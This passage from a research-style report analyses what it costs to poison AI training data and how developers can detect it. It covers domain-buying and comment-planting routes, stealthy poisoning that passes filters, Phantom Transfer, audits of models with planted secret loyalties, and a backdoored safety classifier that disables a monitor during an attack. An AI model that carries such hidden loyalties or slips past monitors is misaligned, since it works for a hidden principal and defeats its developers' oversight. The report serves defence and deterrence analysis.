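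This loyalty was narrow, though, with one kind of cue and one kind of harmful response, whereas the models that Banerjee and Aarne worry about would scheme in situations nobody had foreseen. That could take far more data, a more capable model, or both. Models of all three sizes learned the narrow loyalty about equally well, so there is no sign that larger models learn it more easily.

The fixed-number pattern may apply to loyalties as well. Lamerton and Roger kept the model's exposure to poison at roughly 48,000 samples while cutting the poison's share of the data from 12.5% to 3.125%. The model showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations, with no clear trend as the share fell. They tested only fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence of how many web pages an attacker would need to poison to create a loyalty.

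### The $60 estimate

The most widely quoted price for poisoning comes from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied datasets of captioned images that publishers distribute as lists of web links, so each user downloads the images themselves. Some of the linked domains had expired, and anyone who bought one could serve new images to everyone who later downloaded the dataset. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images, at about a seventh of a cent each.

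The researchers bought a few domains per dataset, returned error messages so that they wouldn't poison anyone's data, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the attack, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. However, an attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not their captions, so the researchers had to find images whose captions already suited their purpose. They budgeted $1,000 for those domains, rather than $60.

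Both prices cover only domain registration, not the attacker's labour. They apply only if victims download the data while the attacker controls the domains and do not check what they receive. Both are also for attacks on image models, so they do not estimate the cost of putting a backdoor in a chatbot.

Carlini and colleagues described a second route that needs hardly any money. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and a false edit made just before the copying stays in the copy even if volunteers remove it from the site minutes later. Souly and colleagues report an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models.

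The researchers notified the publishers of all ten datasets they had studied, and six adopted the recommended check, which exposes a swapped picture by comparing the checksum of each downloaded file with that of the original. They also supplied a fix for the most popular download tool. They notified Wikipedia as well, and proposed copying articles in random order or giving moderators time to act before articles are copied.

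These measures limited the first route but did not close it everywhere. Three datasets released after the researchers first published their warning still had no checksums. Two older face datasets had checksums, but nearly all the available download tools ignored them. A checksum protects only people who verify it, and verification also rejects pictures that their owners have innocently resized. The $60 is best read as the 2023 price of exploiting one weakness in certain datasets.

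### Getting past the filters

An attacker who owns a link in a published dataset is guaranteed that their file reaches whoever downloads it, but most people who post on the web have no such guarantee. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely text planted in public comment sections is to end up in a training dataset. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid tampering with live sites, they replaced comments in archived copies with planted text and ran the pages through the software used to build the open dataset Dolma 3. The planted text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

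At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training set takes about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues gave a range of 100,000 to 1 million and judged this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would cost almost nothing, since they fall on pages without comments, which software can skip. The attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments, which would cost about $630 at an invented price of ten cents each.

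This estimate is almost certainly too low. The simulation bypassed moderators and spam filters. It also used archived pages that were already in the collection, while a real attacker needs a crawler to return after he posts and before anyone deletes the comment. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. The documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would hold about 3% as much poison as 250 of those documents.

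Multiplying 250 by the odds of inclusion therefore combines results from two experiments on quite different texts. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) combines published attacks into larger scenarios but does not assume that success probabilities carry over from one experiment to another, and the same caution applies here. Graf and colleagues found a further mismatch when they looked at developers who use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, the kind with the best-known document count, but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language.

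Most of these losses happen without anyone suspecting an attack. A quality filter that drops a page for bad writing lowers the success probability s, not the detection probability d.

### What the published prices omit

A careful attacker would test his poison before planting it. The 1.3-billion-parameter models that Graf and colleagues trained took about nine hours each on four computers. If each computer has eight chips and a chip costs $3 an hour to rent (another invented price), one test costs about $860. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiment would take about 14,000 chip-hours, or $42,000. An attacker can save most of this by continuing to train a public model, as Souly and colleagues did in their language-switching experiment. But he can't learn from a substitute model how the real developer filters data or conducts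 post-training. Even a successful test on a small model is weak evidence about a large one, because experimenters disagree about whether larger models keep more of the poison or less.

The attacker then has to wait, possibly for months or years, for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it. If he values money a year from now at 20% less than money today, a $1,000,000 benefit that arrives in two years is worth $640,000 to him. He may also have to pay to renew domain registrations in the meantime. One advantage of waiting is that several developers may collect the same planted text.

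Attackers also spend money or time on accounts. The comment estimate relies heavily on sites that let strangers post. Graf and colleagues recommend that site owners require a login and limit how fast each user can post, and either step would raise k. On sites where only established contributors escape scrutiny, the attacker must first spend months making honest contributions.

An insider who controls a private post-training dataset can expect nearly everything he adds to reach the model, so q is close to 1 and each document costs almost nothing. The expense is K, because the attacker has to get hired, or bribe or pressure an existing employee. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less. None of the published prices covers it.

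### Does AI help make poisoning cheaper?

AI has made the text itself very cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prices GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at $0.75 per million input tokens. Services charge more for the text a model writes, but even at ten times that rate, the text of the 250 gibberish documents would cost about $3, and the 100 million tokens of poison in the main agent experiment would cost about $750.

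Large attacks gain the most from using AI to write the poison. Hu and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write theirs on 10,000 technical topics in up to 50 styles. A person spending ten minutes on each of 500,000 documents would need about 40 years of full-time work. Complex behaviours require extra data, but this is much less of an obstacle than it was when people had to write it. Attackers still have to get the data into the training set, and none of these experiments measured how far AI agents could cut the cost of running accounts and placing text.

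AI may also lower the expected punishment. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can now run a capable model on their own computer without an account or a provider's logs, and that this weakens deterrence that relies on identifying the attacker.

### What the omissions do to the payoff

An estimate that leaves out testing, waiting and filtering makes the attack's cost, c, too low and its chance of success, s, too high. The effect on deterrence depends on whether the attacker faces a sanction. Suppose success is worth $1,000,000, and the attack is estimated to cost $60 and succeed 50% of the time, when the true figures are $30,000 and 5%. All of these figures except the $60 are invented. The last two columns show the detection probability at which the attacker breaks even.

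| Execution cost | Success probability | No sanction | $500,000 sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |
| $30,000 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| $60 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| $30,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

An anonymous attacker with nothing to lose is hardly deterred if attempts become either more expensive or less likely to succeed, but not both. He can afford many cheap failures, or a single expensive attempt that will probably work. When both changes apply, he spends an average of $600,000 per success even if nobody detects him, and a developer who catches 40% of attacks can deter him.

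An attacker who faces the sanction is deterred mainly by doubt about success. When success is doubtful, he risks the same $500,000 for a tenth of the expected benefit, so a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter him even if the attempt costs only $60. A developer can therefore deter an employee with a career to lose by using filtering and post-training that make planted behaviour unlikely to survive, even though planting the data costs the employee almost nothing.

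## How likely is poisoning to be noticed, and what does stealth cost the attacker?

The detection probability d is harder to measure than the execution cost because it depends on the developer's staff and procedures as well as its software. Experiments measure only parts of it, such as the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches or the share of audits that expose a poisoned model. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned examples, but the remaining 10% are enough for the attack and nobody investigates the removals, d is zero rather than 0.9.

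The earlier example of an attacker choosing how many documents to plant also relied on the assumption that staying hidden lowers his chance of success. Researchers have tested this on several kinds of model and found that it holds much better for some attacks than for others.

### Attacks designed around the filter

A common defence is to delete unusual examples before training. In 2018 this looked strong, mainly because researchers had tested it against attacks that made no attempt to avoid it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. Some removed examples far from the average of their class or from their nearest neighbours. Others fitted a model to all the data and removed the examples it fitted badly. The filters defeated every existing attack in the experiments.

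The researchers then designed three attacks that took the filters into account. With poison equal to only 3% of the clean data, they raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

The attacks worked partly because these filters compare each example with the rest of the data, which includes the poison. An odd example with several near-copies beside it no longer looks isolated. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of simple classifier and a fixed filter of a certain shape, copies of just two poisoned examples, one per class, can achieve anything that varied poison can. The attacker can therefore bunch the poison together without making it less effective, but this exposes him to filters designed to detect near-identical examples, such as Sagduyu and colleagues' defence.

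The models were simple, and the attacker could see the clean training data and the test questions. Koh and colleagues allowed this on the principle that a defence should withstand a well-informed attacker, but a real attacker would usually do worse.

### The detection game

A developer who misses the poison in the data may still notice something wrong with the trained model, or remove the backdoor without noticing it. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argued that researchers had underestimated defences by studying detection and removal separately. Planting more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

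They defined detectability through a game:

1. The defender's training program produces one image classifier from n clean and m poisoned images, and another from n + m clean images.
2. A fair coin decides which of the two models the defender receives.
3. The defender examines it with the help of a small set of trusted images and guesses whether it contains a backdoor.

The defender's score is the share of correct guesses over many rounds, so random guessing scores 50%. Lukas and Kerschbaum reported a related measure called AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows results for a backdoor triggered by a small visible patch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small images, and ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger ones.

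| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success | Detectability (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

On ImageNet, the attacker has to choose between reliability and stealth, because the detector nearly always flags attacks that usually work. On CIFAR-10, he can poison only five images and get a backdoor that works most of the time and is barely detectable.

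But repairing the model removes a backdoor like that. Lukas and Kerschbaum retrained poisoned models on a small amount of trusted data to weaken any behaviour that data did not support. With trusted images equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, they cut the success rate of all six attacks they had collected to below 5%, while losing at most two percentage points of accuracy. For ImageNet, they needed 2.5%. Removing a backdoor planted with 10 images lowered accuracy by about one point, and removing one planted with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. A developer who routinely repairs every model therefore lowers the attacker's success probability s even when d is close to zero.

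The researchers found no data poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair. They designed one that survived repair, but it was easy to detect. An attacker who controlled the whole training process did much better: the attack still succeeded at least 75% of the time after repair, and detectors achieved an AUC of no more than 0.66. The trade-off seems to arise because a data poisoner can influence what the model learns but not how the model stores it.

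An AUC of 0.96 does not mean that a developer would catch 96% of backdoors, because the detection rate depends on how suspicious a model must look before the developer acts. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also rejects more clean models. The coin toss also means that about half the models in the test are poisoned. Real developers presumably see a much smaller proportion, so a larger share of their alarms would be false.

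### Giving detection risk a weight

In these experiments the attacker could vary only the amount of poison. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* lets him vary how unusual each example looks. The models in this 2026 study predict numbers, such as the interest rate on a loan. The attacker chooses his poisoned examples to maximise

αL − (1−α)R

where L is the model's prediction error after training on the poisoned data, R is the detectability risk, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. An attacker with an α of 1 cares only about damage. With an α of 0.3, he accepts an extra unit of risk only if it brings at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, extra units of damage.

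To calculate R, the researchers fit a line to the clean data and draw parallel lines above and below it, each at a distance equal to the typical scatter of the data. R is the poisoned examples' average squared distance from the upper line multiplied by their average squared distance from the lower one. R is therefore small when the poison is near the edge of the normal scatter, where it looks ordinary but still shifts the fitted line. The researchers rescale L and R so that neither outweighs the other.

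The experiments used four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with poison making up as much as 45% of the data. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Lowering α made the attacks stealthier but reduced the damage they did to undefended models.

The researchers first tried three defences: TRIM, which repeatedly keeps the examples that the model fits best; SEVER, which discards examples with an unusually strong influence on the model; and Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors. When α was 0.1, most of these defences made the model less accurate than it was with no defence, because they removed honest examples and kept the poison. Even when α was 1, some did harm once poison exceeded about 15% of the data. In a simple artificial example, TRIM began to miss poison when it made up about 24% of the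 data, although the researchers had given it the exact number of examples to remove.

This failure is partly due to the settings. Defences that needed the number of removals set in advance discarded 40% of the data, which is bound to hurt when the attack is mild or the poison is scarce. A developer who expected little poison would remove less.

The study also proposes a defence called BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and judges each example against that uncertainty. It accepts examples close to the prediction, rejects distant ones, and marks those in between for inspection. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when poison exceeded about 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attacker was trying to hide. The experiments rejected the examples marked for inspection, so they don't show what a person inspecting those examples would have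 found.

An attacker can make up for the weakness of stealthy examples by planting more of them. The researchers argue that this often takes little extra effort, because a company may collect its data from thousands of identical sensors with the same security flaw. In the earlier worked example, better screening led the attacker to plant fewer documents because every document carried the same risk, but an attacker who can make each example harder to notice may respond by planting more. Someone posting on the public web cannot realistically supply 45% of a language model's training data, so these results apply more directly to sensor networks than to chatbots.

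The weight α describes the attacker's attitude to risk, and R measures how far his data departs from the normal pattern. Neither gives the probability that a particular developer would notice the poisoning.

### A filter that knows what to look for

Every attacker so far has given up something measurable to look normal, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested poison that looked normal without any obvious loss of strength. The researchers fine-tuned language models on up to 52,000 everyday questions with short answers. The answers looked harmless, but models trained on them came to favour a chosen target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. To measure this, they asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean versions of the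 data almost never did.

One of the filters was a language model acting as a judge. In the strongest version of this filter, the judge had the name of the target, an explanation of the method, the name of the model that wrote the answers, and examples of suspicious text. It still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. False alarms alone could account for that rate, since a judge without this information flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

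The filters did work against other attacks. The ordinary judge and a filter based on word frequencies each caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor attack with an odd trigger word. A fully informed judge also caught all the poison in reconstructions of two attacks that hid messages in harmless-looking answers, with no false alarms.

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's models, named the target after training on the filtered data. For comparison, the researchers also removed 10% of the examples at random. The last column shows the results when another model had reworded every answer.

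| Target | Poison the informed judge caught | Success after random removal | Success after the informed judge | Success after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each success rate was measured on 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be chance. Rewording had a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. On the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the success rate from 78% to 24% for Reagan and from 59% to 22% for Stalin, though the rate rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom.

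The researchers also trained a classifier on real samples of the poison, which an ordinary defender wouldn't have. It sorted examples into five groups, clean or one of the four targets, with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

These catch rates may not be typical. The poisoned data had already passed a screen by the same judge model, so a low catch rate was partly to be expected. The researchers saw nothing odd in the samples but did not formally test human reviewers. The attack also changed only a model's stated preferences, which is a much smaller change than making it act on someone's behalf.

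This kind of stealth also has a drawback, because the attack's success depends on the share of the dataset that is poisoned. The backdoors of Souly and colleagues needed a fixed number of poisoned documents, but here 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, and in a version with a trigger half of them were. An outsider posting on websites cannot fill half of a fine-tuning dataset. An employee or a data supplier might, but they would be an obvious suspect if the attack were discovered.

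The attacker would also struggle to predict the result. Draganov and colleagues tried 30 public figures as targets and found that the strength of the effect varied widely between them. An attacker with a particular target in mind would need to run tests first, which adds to the fixed cost of the attack.

### Questioning the finished model

If the data look clean, the developer can still question the model. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions and had another model judge whether something seemed off. The judge flagged models that always favoured Reagan every time, but it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. It did much worse on models that showed their preference only after a trigger. They also used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one language model interrogates another, but its scores barely differed between poisoned and clean models.

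Lamerton and Roger ran a more detailed set of audits on their models with a narrow loyalty to one politician, and varied how much the auditor knew. The least informed auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and the next group knew that models can have secret loyalties. Others also knew either what triggered the loyalty or who the principal was, and the most informed knew both.

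Auditors tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the first words of the model's answer for it, with 30 attempts per technique on each model. Auditors who didn't know whom the model was loyal to found nothing, even when they knew what triggered the loyalty. Once they knew, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and many techniques still failed every time. On models trained with more diluted poison, no technique succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts.

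Finding nothing in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10% per attempt. A developer could make many more attempts, but these would also produce more false leads. When Petri was given both the principal and the activating condition, 40% to 50% of its audits brought out the loyal behaviour in the trained models. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before it had been trained to be loyal.

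Comparing several possible principals helps with this problem. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the five techniques produced loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts when the auditor named the true principal, and in 4% to 8% when he named another politician. An auditor with the right name on his list could therefore pick it out, but long lists are expensive. With 100 possible principals, 100 possible activating conditions and 20 audits for each combination, he would need 200,000 audits. (The two hundreds are invented; 20 is the number Lamerton and Roger used.)

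Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that a model's loyalty to a specific principal gives defenders a place to start, which fits these results. They also mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Whatever its cause, that behaviour was noticed only after release, when an attacker might already have benefited.

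All of these audits treated the model as a black box. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity exposed backdoors. They expect such methods to do better, but did not try them on their own models.

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was. A sample of 100 conversations from the 12.5% dataset would include about 12 poisoned ones, so Haiku gave its top rating to perhaps 40% of them.

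These counts are tiny, and the poison openly encouraged violence and sabotage, so it was much easier to recognise than the answers in *Phantom Transfer*. Neither team tried to teach a model a harmful loyalty with data that looked innocent. The monitor raised two false alarms each time, so a smaller share of its alarms were real as the poison became rarer. In a dataset scraped from the web, poison could be thousands of times rarer.

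### Two hundred and fifty documents among 100 million

Suppose a developer collects 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. These rates are invented, and are far better than the ones just described. The filter flags 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so about one in 445 flagged documents is poisoned.

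If the developer deletes everything flagged without looking at it, the false alarms hardly matter, because they remove only 0.1% of the clean data. Only 25 poisoned documents remain, probably too few for the attack to work, but the developer never finds out that there was an attack. An attacker who learns the filter's catch rate can plant 2,500 documents so that about 250 survive. If the filter caught 99%, he would have to plant 25,000 for the same number to survive.

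Silent removal therefore multiplies the attacker's planting costs. An attacker who needed about 6,300 web comments at an invented price of ten cents each would now need 63,000, raising his bill from $630 to $6,300. If success is worth $1,000,000, the chance of success is 0.5 and he faces no sanction, the break-even detection probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.987. If success is worth $10,000, he gives up even with no risk of detection, because he would spend $6,300 for an expected return of $5,000. An attacker who can write poison that the filter doesn't recognise avoids most of the extra cost.

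Investigation works differently, and it can make even a poor filter useful. Suppose a filter flags each poisoned document with a probability of only 1%. The chance that it flags at least one of the 250 is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

This assumes that the flags are independent. If the filter treats all the documents alike, the chance could be as low as 1%.

Somebody also has to read a flagged document to discover the attack. If staff read one in ten flagged documents and always recognise poison, the chance of discovery falls from 92% to 22%. If they read one in a hundred, it falls to 2.5%.

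The better filter is very useful to an investigator even though more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Reading all 100,000 flagged documents at five minutes each would take about 8,350 hours, or more than four years of one person's work, but the developer doesn't need to read them all. A random sample of 1,000 flagged documents would take about 83 hours to read and would have an 89% chance of including at least one poisoned document. A random sample of the same size from the whole collection would have a 0.25% chance.

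This estimate is weakest in assuming that readers recognise a poisoned document when they see one. The web is full of broken pages and spam, so a page that turns into gibberish halfway through may not look like an attack. If readers recognise only one poisoned document in ten, the chance of detection falls from 89% to 20%. They might recognise almost none of the answers in *Phantom Transfer* as poisoned.

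When developers recognise a poisoned document, they can search for others that share its wording, account or web domain, and delay training until the search is finished. A single document can therefore raise d, which concerns the whole attack. The accounts and domains may also help identify the attacker, which raises the expected sanction F. A developer who deletes flagged documents automatically may lose this evidence.

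Removing flagged documents thus mainly raises the attacker's cost, while investigating them raises his risk. An attacker who plants 2,500 documents so that enough survive removal also makes investigation easier, because a sample of 1,000 flagged documents will then almost certainly include some of his. In the earlier worked example, an 89% chance of detection would deter the attacker who faces a $500,000 sanction, but not the one who faces no sanction.

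## How do layered controls change the calculation?

Developers can use other controls besides filtering, and different controls affect different terms of the payoff formula. Layered controls are defences at several stages, all of which an attack must pass, so the attacker has to weigh their combined effect.

### From the source of the data to the sanction

The first layer is source vetting. If a developer takes text only from chosen websites and suppliers, an outsider must either get into one of those sources, which takes time or money, or give up. Provenance records help staff trace a bad document to its source, though they block nothing by themselves. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable web address and collection time for scraped text, and the name of the model for text written by AI.

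Filtering, the next layer, has little effect on an insider who can read the filter's code and test his poison against it beforehand. Developers can also train in a way that tolerates some poison. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides the training data among several models that vote on each answer, so poison in one model's share affects only that model's vote. This lowers the success probability s without raising the detection probability d, and it keeps honest data that a filter would have removed by mistake. However, the method is for simple yes-or-no classifiers trained on tables of data with flipped labels, which are very different from large language models.

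Access controls and tamper-proof logs mostly affect insiders. If two people must approve every change to a dataset, a dishonest employee has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Storage that nobody can overwrite preserves the evidence, and a log that names the employee makes a sanction more likely. These controls are weakest against executives. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security rules, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

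Once the model is trained, auditors can look for planted behaviour, and the developer can weaken it by retraining on trusted data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing every version saved during training, which should also help identify when a behaviour appeared and which data caused it. After release, the operator can monitor the model's output, block suspicious actions and limit the model to narrow tasks. Narrow tasks also reduce the attacker's benefit B, because a backdoored model isn't worth much if it can't reach anything valuable.

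Attribution and sanction are the last layer, and the legal penalty is uncertain even for a known insider. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. They expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether it covers an employee who uses authorised access to corrupt a model.

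The table shows the likely direction of each effect. Researchers have measured few of these effects, so most entries are inferences from how the controls work.

| Control | Effect on an outsider | Effect on an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Source vetting and provenance records | Vetting raises c and lowers s; records raise d and F a little | Records raise d and F; vetting does little |
| Filtering | Lowers s or raises c; raises d if staff investigate | Little effect if he knows the filter |
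| Access control and tamper-proof logs | Raises c for a break-in; no effect on planted web pages | Raises c, d and F |
| Audits of the trained model | Raise d; repair lowers s | The same, but weaker if he knows the tests |
| Monitoring in use | Lowers s; raises d if the benefit builds up slowly | The same, unless he can tamper with the monitor |
| Attribution and sanction | Raises F if investigators can identify and reach him | Raises F considerably |

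### What gets through three layers

Suppose a developer has a data filter, a model audit and a monitor, and each catches 60% of attacks in time to stop them. (The figures are again invented.) If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4%. Three mediocre defences together catch 93.6% of attacks.

Now suppose that a fifth of attacks share a feature that defeats all three layers. Each layer can still catch 60% of attacks overall if it catches 75% of the rest, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The share that gets through is then

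0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.2125

or 21.25%, more than three times as much. A developer who tested each layer separately would get the same 60% in both cases and could not tell them apart.

The next table applies these figures to the earlier worked example, in which success is worth $1,000,000, the chance of success is 0.5 and an attempt costs $1,000.

| Defences | Attacks that get through | Sanction needed to break even |
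|---|---|---|
| One layer | 40% | $332,000 |
| Three independent layers | 6.4% | $33,000 |
| Three layers with a shared blind spot | 21.25% | $134,000 |

Adding layers therefore makes modest sanctions effective. Losing a job might deter someone who faces three independent layers, but deterring the same person with one layer would take a much harsher sanction. With no sanction, the attacker still expects to make $31,000 against the three layers.

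These figures are for a random mix of attacks, but attackers choose their methods. An attacker who knows about the blind spot will use it every time, so his detection probability is zero, and no sanction can deter him because he never expects to face it. The 21.25% figure applies only to an attacker who can't tell whether his attack has the feature. The developer therefore benefits a good deal from keeping the blind spot secret, but would benefit more from finding and closing it.

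### When layers fail together

Engineers met this problem earlier, when they used several versions of a program to guard against bugs. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied what they had learned to systems that detect intruders. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and θ_B(x) the same for detector B. Averaged over all the attacks that might arrive, these give the overall miss rates Q_A and Q_B. If the two detectors fail independently on any given attack, the probability that both miss the next one is

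Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, cov, is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. For two of the layers with the shared blind spot, the product of their miss rates is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the covariance is 0.09, so 25% of attacks get past both.

In some of the software experiments that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the covariance was much larger than the product. Combining versions still helped, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. The covariance can also be negative, in which case the combination does better than independent controls would. For example, if A misses only attacks that B catches, no attack gets past both.

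Defenders can make layers different in three ways. Separation keeps the layers apart, for example by having different teams build them. Forced diversity requires the layers to use different methods. Tailored diversity makes each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

A layer tailored to the attacks that other layers miss can help more than one with a higher overall catch rate. If the developer whose layers share a blind spot adds a fourth layer like the first three, the share of attacks that gets through falls only from 21.25% to 20.3%. If she instead adds a layer that catches half of the attacks in the blind spot and nothing else, the share falls to 11.25%, although this layer catches only 10% of attacks overall. Littlewood and Strigini advise measuring detectors against each type of attack separately, because an average doesn't show which attacks each detector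 misses. They were writing about network intrusion and had no data on poisoning, but the equation holds for any two detectors that meet its assumption.

Shared training data is one feature of AI development that could make the covariance large. A developer may build the filter, the auditor and the monitor from the same language model, or train them on the same collection of known attacks, so all three may miss an unfamiliar attack.

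Layers can also share a detection method. The judge that Draganov and colleagues told exactly what to look for still missed at least 94% of their poison, because the text looked innocent. A second judge of the same kind would probably add little. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a white paper, describes attacks that split the poison between pre-training and post-training so that it may look innocuous at each stage. If a different team checked each stage, both could miss the attack even if they checked carefully.

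An insider can create a correlated failure deliberately. If he can run the defences privately, he can discard each version of his attack that they catch and keep trying. He would need about 16 versions on average to get past the three independent layers and about five to get past the three with the blind spot. He loses time on each failed version but faces no sanction, because nobody else sees it. Testing against an audit is slower than testing against a filter, because each audit test requires a trained model.

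Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filters among separate teams so that no employee knows the whole system. They also suggest canary tests, in which staff plant known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them. These tests should reveal that someone has weakened a filter, but they can't show whether the filters miss kinds of poison that staff don't know about.

The monitor may also be poisoned. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that Bowers and colleagues (2026) used 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content. The damage to its normal performance was too small to notice in testing. If the same trigger activates the main model's backdoor and disables the monitor, the monitor will work well except during the attack. The agenda suggests obtaining monitors from an independent source. That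 should help against an insider at one company, but less against poisoned web pages that both the developer and the monitor's supplier have collected.

### Two plans for defending a developer

Banerjee and Aarne group the defences into four approaches:

- Infrastructure security protects the data, the filters and the finished model from tampering.
- Data auditing filters the training data and records its origin.
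- Model auditing examines the trained model's behaviour and internal workings.
- AI control assumes that the model may be compromised anyway and limits what it can do in use.

The four approaches cover different stages, so they offer some separation and forced diversity. Banerjee and Aarne argue that no single approach is enough and that all four are underdeveloped. Experiments support parts of this argument. For example, they show that data filters are weak against *Phantom Transfer* and that black-box audits are weak against hidden triggers. Banerjee and Aarne do not test the four approaches together against the same attacks, so the claim that they work well in combination is a judgement. They also do not measure how much secrecy about filters slows attackers.

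In a hypothetical calculation, they assume a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. An attacker whose backdoor needs about 287,000 tokens would have to plant 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of the data. They conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter isn't enough. But the filter would also force the attacker to plant a thousand times as much text, which raises his costs in the same way as the silent removal described earlier.

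*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes three levels of security. It is mainly concerned with secret loyalties in future systems that can do AI research as well as human experts. Under Plan A, the company developing the model prevents anyone from replacing the deployed model with a different one, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B drops the data record, and Plan C also drops the protection against replacement, leaving only the audits.

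The data record that separates Plan A from Plan B raises both d and F in the payoff formula. Auditors can search it for the cause of any suspicious behaviour, and investigators can use it to trace an altered file. Without it, an insider can add data that leaves no trace except in the model.

The difference between Plans B and C shows that layers multiply only along one route, and an attacker can choose another. Suppose poisoning has to pass the three independent layers above, and detection brings a $500,000 sanction. The attacker would lose about $437,000 on average. If he could instead swap in a doctored model for $10,000, with a 90% chance of success if undetected and a 30% chance of detection, he would gain $470,000 on average. Better data filters would not change his decision. Forethought similarly concludes, without the arithmetic, that swapping the model is probably the easiest way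 to create a secretly loyal AI under Plan C.

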